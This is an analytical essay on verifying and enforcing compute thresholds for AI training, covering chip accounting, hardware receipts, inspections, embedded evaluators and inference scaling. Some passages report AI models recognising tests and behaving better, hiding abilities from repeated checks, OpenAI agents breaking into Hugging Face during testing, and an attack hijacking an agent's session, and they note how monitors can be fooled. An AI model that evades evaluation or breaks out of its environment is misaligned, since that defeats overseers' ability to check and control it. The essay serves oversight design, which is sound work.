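*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Alexander's argument that efficient open models have made the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP "structurally obsolete". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below it. Lowering the limit would cover more such models, but the same paper cites Puri's warning that limits low enough to stop attacks with very small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. The lower level therefore has to be a compromise, because no single level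 can catch every dangerous model without also catching harmless ones.

Kumar and Manning consider a limit set relative to the largest existing model, covering every new model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast is that this limit would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would give inspectors a steady workload, and nobody would have to justify a particular power of ten. However, the limit would rise with the largest model even if models just below the limit were dangerous. It would also be useless as a ban, because each record-sized run it permitted would raise the limit for the next.

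## Checking that a declared size is true

In 2023 davidad suggested that cryptographic proofs could show whether a declared size is true, but he left the design for later. Inspectors need to know how much computation a developer's chips performed and which earlier models contributed to the starting weights and the training data. Researchers have produced detailed designs for checking the amount of computation but have made much less progress on tracing the earlier models.

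### Accounting for every chip

Much of this work builds on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which came out four months before davidad's post. Shavit considers a developer that will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. Inspectors therefore need a good chance of catching cheating, but they don't have to make it impossible.

Inspectors cannot directly observe that a secret run did not take place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an indirect method called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to carry out a forbidden run.

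Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their peak rate. In 90 days they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If verified records account for 95 per cent of that, the remainder is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is far too little to break Aguirre's ban at 10²⁷ but enough to break the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴. The unexplained computation also adds up from one quarter to the next, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue later.

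The calculation is useless if the operator has more chips than it declares. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give countries 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-H100 limit into declared facilities. Each country would also submit a register of these chips, listing their type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and keep using them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

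New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the specialized memory that AI chips need. Export policy may lead to some tracking even without a treaty. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the United States could introduce these checks in about a year.

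### Finding undeclared chips

Chips sold before tracking begins are a harder problem. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough but very high upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

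Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot facilities of about 10 megawatts (10,000 H100-equivalents), but not much smaller ones. Their estimate depends mainly on cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

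The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres. The program found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, so the study doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one study and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

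A site with 1,000 H100s is too small to spot reliably. At the draft treaty's assumed speed, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and 10²⁵ in about four months, but it would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷. Developers may also be able to spread one run over many sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

### Checking the records of a run

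At a declared facility, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They still have to find out what the chips are computing.

In Shavit's plan, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) occasionally logs a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would work with a hash of the snapshot, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the weights from the hash. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the training data, the settings and periodic copies of the weights. When inspectors select a chip, the developer has to show which transcript matches that chip's snapshots. A snapshot that matches no transcript suggests an undeclared run.

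Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of a site's chips. If a secret run used 1,000 of 10,000 chips, a sample of 50 would include at least one chip from the run 99.5 per cent of the time. If the run used only 100 chips, inspectors would have to sample about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including one.

A dishonest developer could also write a false transcript, so inspectors repeat parts of the run. They load one checkpoint, carry out the declared steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the transcript omits some of the training between the two, the weights won't match. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation spread over many chips doesn't give exactly the same result each time.

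Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, add tests that take less compute than retraining to decide which segments of a run to repeat. One test compares how far the weights moved between two checkpoints with how far they moved in nearby segments. Inspectors then repeat the suspicious segments. They also repeat some random ones, because if a developer cheated in every segment, none would stand out.

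For example, a developer might save 1,000 checkpoints and falsify 5 per cent of the segments between them. Repeating 60 random segments would catch at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time, using 6 per cent of the original run's compute. With 10,000 checkpoints, the same check would use only 0.6 per cent, but for a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters the checkpoints would take up 2,000 terabytes instead of 200.

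Repeating a run requires the developer's code, data and weights. A government can demand these from its own companies. Rival states would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Measurements from outside the chip reveal fewer secrets. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current to AI hardware for 23.4 hours. A monitor using a statistical model of the current during idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise it. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 1,000 sensors would have about 2,700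 false alarms a day.

An operator could also defeat the monitor by training secretly while inspectors were recording the reference current. The method distinguishes training from inference but doesn't count the operations in either. It would classify a teacher model's generation of training data as permitted inference, although davidad's rule counts that work.

Other designs use a cluster's network connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves the cluster as evidence for later checks, but does not deal with undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections instead. In their example, chips are linked in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections are enough for answering users' questions but not for training across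 groups. A single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so this works better if the ban's threshold is higher than the draft treaty's.

### Chips that keep their own count

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the accounting into the hardware. davidad, who put this problem off in 2023, is a co-author. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see the data going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its records.

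The second processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, showing how many operations went into it. If three chips contributed 4 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP to a result, its receipt would show 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The receipts would also have to record where each contribution came from, to avoid double counting. The system could then calculate the total for the finished model by following the receipts back to the random starting weights, and the developer could prove that this total was below a limit without revealing the exact figure.

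The processor could also enforce a limit by refusing to continue a large run without a licence. davidad's original idea was for chips to enforce agreed rules by themselves and report nothing to any authority. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because a chip cannot recognise malicious intent. They also expect occasional physical inspections to be necessary.

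Many chips already in use lack such a processor, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofitted hardware and firmware changes as well as new designs.

### What is ready

Physical inspection is the only part of this that governments could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research, though access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, experts' forecasts for hardware that rival states could use to check each other range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

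| Method | Time needed | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | None | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checking the location, users and uses of exported chips | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| One version of the second processor, for fitting to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| On-chip monitoring that can withstand covert attacks by a capable state | Two to five years to develop, plus time to install | Scher and colleagues |

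The last estimate dates from 2024. Scher and colleagues kept it unchanged in late 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since then.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons before the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on how to measure them. Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded far away. The strength of those waves depends on the rock as well as the explosion, and the rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried them better than the rock in Nevada. Formulas based on Nevada tests therefore made Soviet tests look too large. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit.

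The treaty called for the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, but only after ratification, which the United States delayed. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. A new protocol then gave both sides the right to measure on site any test planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

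Governments could avoid part of this dispute by agreeing in advance on a method for counting compute and a margin of error. They would also need trustworthy reference measurements. Kimpson's recordings of permitted work serve much the same purpose as the yields of past tests. But finding an undeclared violation would be harder than it was with nuclear tests, because other countries can record the waves from a 150-kiloton explosion, while a training run in an ordinary-looking building may produce no signal that anyone outside would notice.

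### Where the weights and data came from

Even a perfect count of the chips' operations would not show which other models contributed to a model's training. In the earlier example, model Z's last fine-tuning run used 10²⁴ FLOP and data written by a much larger teacher model, T. Records from the chips that trained Z would correctly show 10²⁴ FLOP. But T might have written the data a year earlier in another country, and the text file would carry no reliable sign of whether a person or a model wrote it.

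If T ran on chips that issue receipts, its answers could come with a receipt showing that a model contributed. But the developer could copy the text into a new file without the receipt, so a missing receipt doesn't prove that no model contributed. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that extra compute could enter a run through supposed training data, and they think the problem is probably solvable.

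Starting weights are easier to check. An inspector can choose a seed, a number from which a standard program generates a series of random numbers. If the first checkpoint matches that series, the developer did not start from an existing model. Choi and colleagues similarly fix the order of the data by hashing the dataset and using the result as the seed for shuffling it. A developer could keep making tiny changes to the dataset until it got an order it wanted, but even a trillion attempts would let it hide only about 40 bits of information in the order.

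These methods could check two of the safe harbour's conditions, random starting weights and random order. Checking the other condition, that the data existed before September 2021, requires cryptographic timestamps. To make one, someone publishes a document's hash where nobody can alter it later, such as in a printed newspaper or a public ledger with many independent copies. Anyone who has the document can later recompute the hash and confirm that the document existed when the hash was published. One published hash can cover a whole archive if the archivist hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Proving that a document belongs to an archive of a billion then takes only about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

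Nobody can backdate such a timestamp. If someone first published the hash of a 2019 web page in 2023, the timestamp proves only that the page existed by 2023. Developers who want to use the safe harbour therefore depend on hashes that others published before September 2021, or on weaker evidence such as a library's records. A timestamp also doesn't show who wrote a document. That hardly matters for text from 2019, but a chatbot could have written a file timestamped in 2025.

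For newer data, inspectors would have to rely mostly on ordinary investigation. Receipts that include hashes of the training files would at least prevent a developer from showing auditors a dataset other than the one it used. Inspectors could also look at contracts with data suppliers, interview staff and encourage whistleblowers. They would have a good chance of discovering a teacher model that generated trillions of tokens, because a project that large needs many chips and leaves records, but they could easily miss a few thousand excellent examples from a model abroad. Governments could therefore verify a limit on single runs, like the draft treaty's, well before they could verify the total for a whole compute graph.

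## Inspecting runs above the lower threshold

Under davidad's proposal, once a developer declares a run above the lower threshold, inspectors would examine it and could stop it. He describes their work in only a few lines. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers inspections in much more detail, though for smaller runs.

### Two inspection procedures

davidad wants state or international inspectors who specialise in frontier training runs. The developer would have to set aside a fixed share of the run's compute for their tests during training. Inspectors could pause the run, subject to appeal, if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place.

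Because the test depends on the precautions, two developers with equally capable models might get different answers. A model that can break into computers might be allowed to continue training on an isolated cluster with well-guarded weights, but not on one with an internet connection. davidad would tie the precautions to written standards for cybersecurity, formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what its specification requires) and determinism (getting exactly the same result each time, so inspectors can repeat part of a run). He noted that most of these standards did not exist yet.

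The treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a report and access to all the code and training data before any run above 10²² FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, the treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints, and it can order a pause to the run or a whole class of runs if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

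The two plans differ most when inspectors are unsure. Under davidad's plan, training goes on unless they find evidence of danger, while under the treaty it cannot start until both countries agree. The treaty's rule is safer if the tests are poor, but either government could use it to block a rival's harmless run. The treaty has a process for settling disputes, but its article on training doesn't let the developer appeal.

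Approval could also take longer than the run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs 10²² FLOP in about seven hours. Inspectors stationed permanently at large sites would not have to travel but would still need time to read the code. The technical body can presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, which would shorten the queue.

### A one per cent oversight budget

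davidad does not say what share of the compute inspectors should get. Suppose it is 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run that lasts 100 days. The run would need about 29,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and would perform 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so the inspectors' share equals one day of training. Ten checks would get 10²³ FLOP each.

If the model has 500 billion active parameters, producing a token takes about 10¹² FLOP, and each check has enough compute for 100 billion tokens. At a million tokens per attempt, inspectors could try 1,000 long tasks 100 times each. They could also use a tenth of a check's compute to fine-tune the model on 3.3 billion tokens, to bring out abilities it doesn't show by default. This amount of compute seems generous for most purposes.

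The rule would have to specify whether the share is measured in calculations or chip time, because chips usually perform fewer calculations per second when generating text than when training. If inspectors received 1 per cent of the chips and achieved 10 per cent utilisation instead of 40 per cent, they would get only a quarter as many calculations.

Ten evenly spaced checks leave ten days between them, during which the run uses another 10²⁵ FLOP. That equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk and is almost half of GPT-4's training compute. Even spacing is also inefficient, because the total doubles between days 10 and 20 but grows by only 11 per cent between days 90 and 100. Inspectors could save most of their checks for after the run exceeds the training compute of models they already know. If the largest of those took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten checks in the second half of the run would come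 every five days, and no interval would add more than 10 per cent to the total.

If the tests take three days and training continues, the model receives another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as DeepSeek-V3's entire training, before anyone has the results. The developer could pause training for each check, but ten three-day pauses would add a month. By Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million in chip time for a run this size, the oversight compute would cost $700,000 and the month of idle chips $21 million. Companies would therefore have more reason to object to the delay than to the oversight budget.

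### What tests during training can show

A half-trained model can look less capable than it is. It may not yet have learned to follow instructions or use tools, and a little more training may improve it a lot. Inspectors who want to know what a thief could do with a stolen checkpoint would have to do some of that training themselves.

Tests of finished models have limits too. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can significantly change the results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model failing a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A randomised trial with beginners would be more convincing,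 but nobody could run one in the time between two checks. Inspectors would need such trials on earlier models to learn which quick tests to trust.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published a paper in November arguing that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

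A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. This doesn't show that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that block further progress.

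More checks help only if their mistakes are independent. If each check had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability, ten checks would all miss it in about one run in a thousand. But a model that hides an ability from one check will probably hide it from the next. False alarms may add up more readily. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a safe run, ten checks would stop about 40 per cent of safe runs at least once.

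Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to see how a company uses and monitors its models, because the danger depends on this as well as on the models themselves. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such work, testing models for deceptive behaviour. But the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing, supports the conclusion.

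Continuous monitoring can cover some of the time between checks. OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In 30 minutes the example run performs about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 1/480 of what it performs between evenly spaced checks. Monitoring is most useful in reinforcement learning, where models often act with software tools, because a model that is only learning to predict text takes no actions to monitor.

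### Pausing a run and appealing

Pausing a run is technically simple because developers regularly save checkpoints in case hardware fails. But somebody could still use or steal the latest checkpoint, so a pause order should also cover use of the model and the security of its weights. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that when OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, the pause covered inference as well as training.

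OpenAI's other pauses that summer resembled davidad's rule but were self-imposed. After deciding that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on them and kept many jobs paused until they met the new standard. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. An inspector could set similar conditions for restarting a run.

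davidad doesn't say who would hear an appeal or how quickly. The run would have to stay paused in the meantime, or the order would achieve little. In the example, each day of waiting costs $700,000 in chip time, so a panel that had to decide within a week would limit that loss to about $5 million. The developer might lose more if a competitor released its model first.

### Independent inspectors and trade secrets

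davidad would exclude inspectors with a past or present conflict of interest with the company they inspect, but he also wants people with relevant experience. Most of that experience comes from working at a few companies. His wording would let a former OpenAI employee inspect Anthropic, even if she still held OpenAI shares and would gain from a delay. It also doesn't cover inspectors who hope for a job at the company later. A ban on owning shares in any AI developer and a waiting period before taking a job at one would address both problems.

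The number of inspectors needed looks manageable. The forecast for 2028 implied about 12 runs above 10²⁵ FLOP at any time. Assigning each run six inspectors, the size of the teams evaluators recently placed at Anthropic and OpenAI, would take about 72 people. Round-the-clock cover would take more, since keeping one inspector always on duty requires four people working 42 hours a week, not counting leave.

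Governments already employ some people suited to inspecting runs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Their attack could take control of the agent's computer session and worked about half the time. The testers were checking product security under a voluntary agreement, not inspecting training. Such institutes may get deep access only to models developed in their own countries, so Scholefield and colleagues expect that the institutes would have to accept each other's results under an international agreement.

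The draft treaty avoids that problem by sending inspectors from both powers, but this makes secrets harder to protect. Scher and colleagues propose supervising and logging inspectors' access to the data and forbidding them to take any away. An inspector could still remember a clever training method, and Scher and colleagues accept leaks as one of the treaty's risks. A company that wanted to use a new method would also have to reveal it to get it onto the approved list.

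### Powers in existing law

EU law probably comes closest to combining a size threshold with inspection by a public authority. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute crosses 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer learns that it will. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce serious risks or take a model off the market, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. None of these articles explicitly lets it halt training.

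Companies' compliance plans also focus on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the AI Act and California's SB 53, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only sometimes to models it uses internally. American authorities can still act after an incident. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

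### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's own criterion, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

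Access improved in October, when six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They still could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. An inspector checking a run's size would need more access than METR has, because the usual formula requires the number of active parameters, which is part of the architecture.

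People who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said the companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, and the negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

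OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR's agreement, the most relevant to davidad's plan, covers the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR can sample checkpoints, read records from training and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo has a team of six at the company for four months to test claims specific enough to disprove, such as that training did not reward models for working against their developers.

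Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo, at least, is mainly in contact with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

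In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, state inspectors would learn less if staff were afraid to talk to them, so a law would need to protect those conversations.

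The reported terms let evaluators investigate and publish, but not pause a run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little effect on companies' decisions. Publication gives evaluators some influence, but a report may appear months after the run has finished.

### Safety cases before training continues

In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls a safety case an aspiration because it doubts that anyone can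 yet make one as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

Its guidelines include unalterable records of agents' actions, attempts to break out of the training environment using checkpoints from the run, and monitors that can pause the run automatically. They do not cover internal or external use of the model. Mowshowitz thinks companies that fully implemented them would be far ahead of current practice, but he doesn't know whether that would be enough.

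By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says an internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI therefore still judges the safety of its own models. davidad's inspectors could take over that role, and they would start with a written argument to test.

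| Arrangement | Does size trigger it? | Who can stop a run in progress? |
|---|---|---|
| davidad's plan | Yes, at a level he leaves open | Inspectors, subject to appeal |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Yes, above 10²² FLOP | The treaty's technical body |
| EU AI Act | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission has no explicit power to do so |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | No | Anthropic |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | No, though METR is examining the largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI |
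| OpenAI's safety cases | No fixed size; they apply to "frontier" reinforcement learning | OpenAI |

Some of the standards that davidad found missing may come from industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, Mowshowitz reports. OpenAI has since called for shared limits at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, says the company wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Inspectors could measure perplexity at every checkpoint with little compute, and it would reflect improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses. But like any test of a model, it can't be used until training is under way, so inspectors couldn't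 use it to choose which runs to inspect from the start.

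## Forbidding runs above the higher threshold

Davidad wrote that above the upper threshold, "execution is forbidden by default". Most of his post concerns training, and the inspectors it describes specialise in training runs. But a computer also executes a compute graph when it runs a finished model, and that graph includes all the computation used to train the model. Governments would have to decide whether the ban also covers running finished models, because that determines whether it applies to models already above the limit.

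### Training or any use

Read literally, the ban would treat each new answer from a model above the limit as a forbidden execution, so operators would have to switch such models off on the day it took effect.

A model just below the limit might cross it through use if the regulator added the compute for all its answers to the model's graph. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP and the graph comes to 9.9 × 10²⁶, which leaves 10²⁵. If the model has 500 billion active parameters, each token takes about 10¹² FLOP, so 10 trillion tokens would use up the remainder. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day would reach the limit in ten days.

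davidad's wording points to a narrower count, though. He measures the causal history of the proposed execution, and one user's conversation isn't part of the history of another's. Counted separately, an answer of 1,000 tokens adds only 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the model could go on giving such answers for ever. Only work in which each step builds on earlier steps would accumulate. If 10,000 AI agents shared their results and each wrote 100 tokens a second, they would use up the 10²⁵ FLOP in just under four months.

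In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into any output, explicitly counting both running the model and training it. The agents' shared work would eventually exceed that limit. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human apply the same figure to training alone, which would let the agents continue. Until governments agree to lift the cap, the appendixes also prohibit deploying any model whose training exceeded it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, another draft, also defines compute to include the resources for deploying and running AI.

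A ban that covers only training fits davidad's stated aim better, since he wanted to prevent accidents during training runs. People would also find it easier to accept, because they could keep using the models they have.

### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues take this approach in their draft treaty, which doesn't count answering questions as training. For existing models, it caps only further training. Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the treaty, gives two reasons in *The Closing Window* for letting people run these models. He does not consider them catastrophically dangerous, and their continued use would reduce the ban's economic and political burden.

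The first reason is the most important, because a ban on training does little about a dangerous model that someone has already trained. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it. He estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size would just fit.

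Deleting the model would not reassure a rival government, because developers make many copies of the weights during training and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor even small clusters, either by looking for forbidden work such as weapons design or by checking that the chips run only approved models. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult.

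A training ban therefore has to come into force before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to use. The events of 2026 make it harder to assume there is still time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested rather than trained, so a training ban would not have shut them down.

### Speed limits on use

Aguirre adds a second cap, of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, on how fast an AI system may run. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human define this rate as the compute used for the next output divided by the time between outputs.

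About 100,000 H100s running at their peak 16-bit rate would reach the cap. Aguirre also estimates that 100 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, costing about $5 million, can run a model at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10,000 B200s would reach the cap. He presumably assumed 4-bit numbers for the B200. A speed limit therefore needs a rule about number formats, just as a limit on total compute does.

*A Narrow Path* reportedly sets its limit ten times lower, at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is about 10,000 H100s running at full speed, which is roughly the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably spot.

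Both figures are far above the speed of the systems that have caused trouble so far. Suppose each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face test wrote 100 tokens a second with a model of 500 billion active parameters. Together they would have run at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than 1/800 of Aguirre's cap. He designed the cap to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and it would do little about smaller accidents.

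It is also unclear how the cap applies to a company with many customers. The definition applies to one series of outputs, but Aguirre's suggested approximation uses the speed of the whole cluster. Under that approximation, a chat service running on 200,000 H100s could exceed the cap even if no customer used more than a few chips at a time.

### More computation for each answer

Inference scaling means getting better results from a finished model by letting it do more computation on each question. The model may reason at greater length, or it may make many attempts and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how much this helps:

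Effective training compute, in powers of ten = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

Ten times as much inference thus has the same effect as five times as much training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The studies he draws on support any factor from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, so the equivalent could be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

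A developer can stay well below the limit set by a ban on large training runs and still reach much of the capability above it, which weakens the ban. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the three main threshold regimes, those of the EU, the United States and the UK, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

Counting inference as part of the graph would hardly help. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and normally answers in 1,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 times as much inference, the answer takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which eight H100s at 10 per cent utilisation could perform in about 42 minutes. This adds only two millionths to the model's total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Ord's rule, extra inference multiplies the model's effective compute, but it only adds to the graph's total. A ban on executing large graphs could therefore stop every model above the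 limit and still allow a smaller model that performs just as well on some tasks.

The technique has limits. Ord notes that many methods eventually stop benefiting from more computation, although OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest where the model can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming, or where a task takes people a long time. If each answer takes 10,000 times the compute, a given number of chips can produce only one ten-thousandth as many answers. That would slow mass misuse, but a single break-in or weapon design might need only a few good answers.

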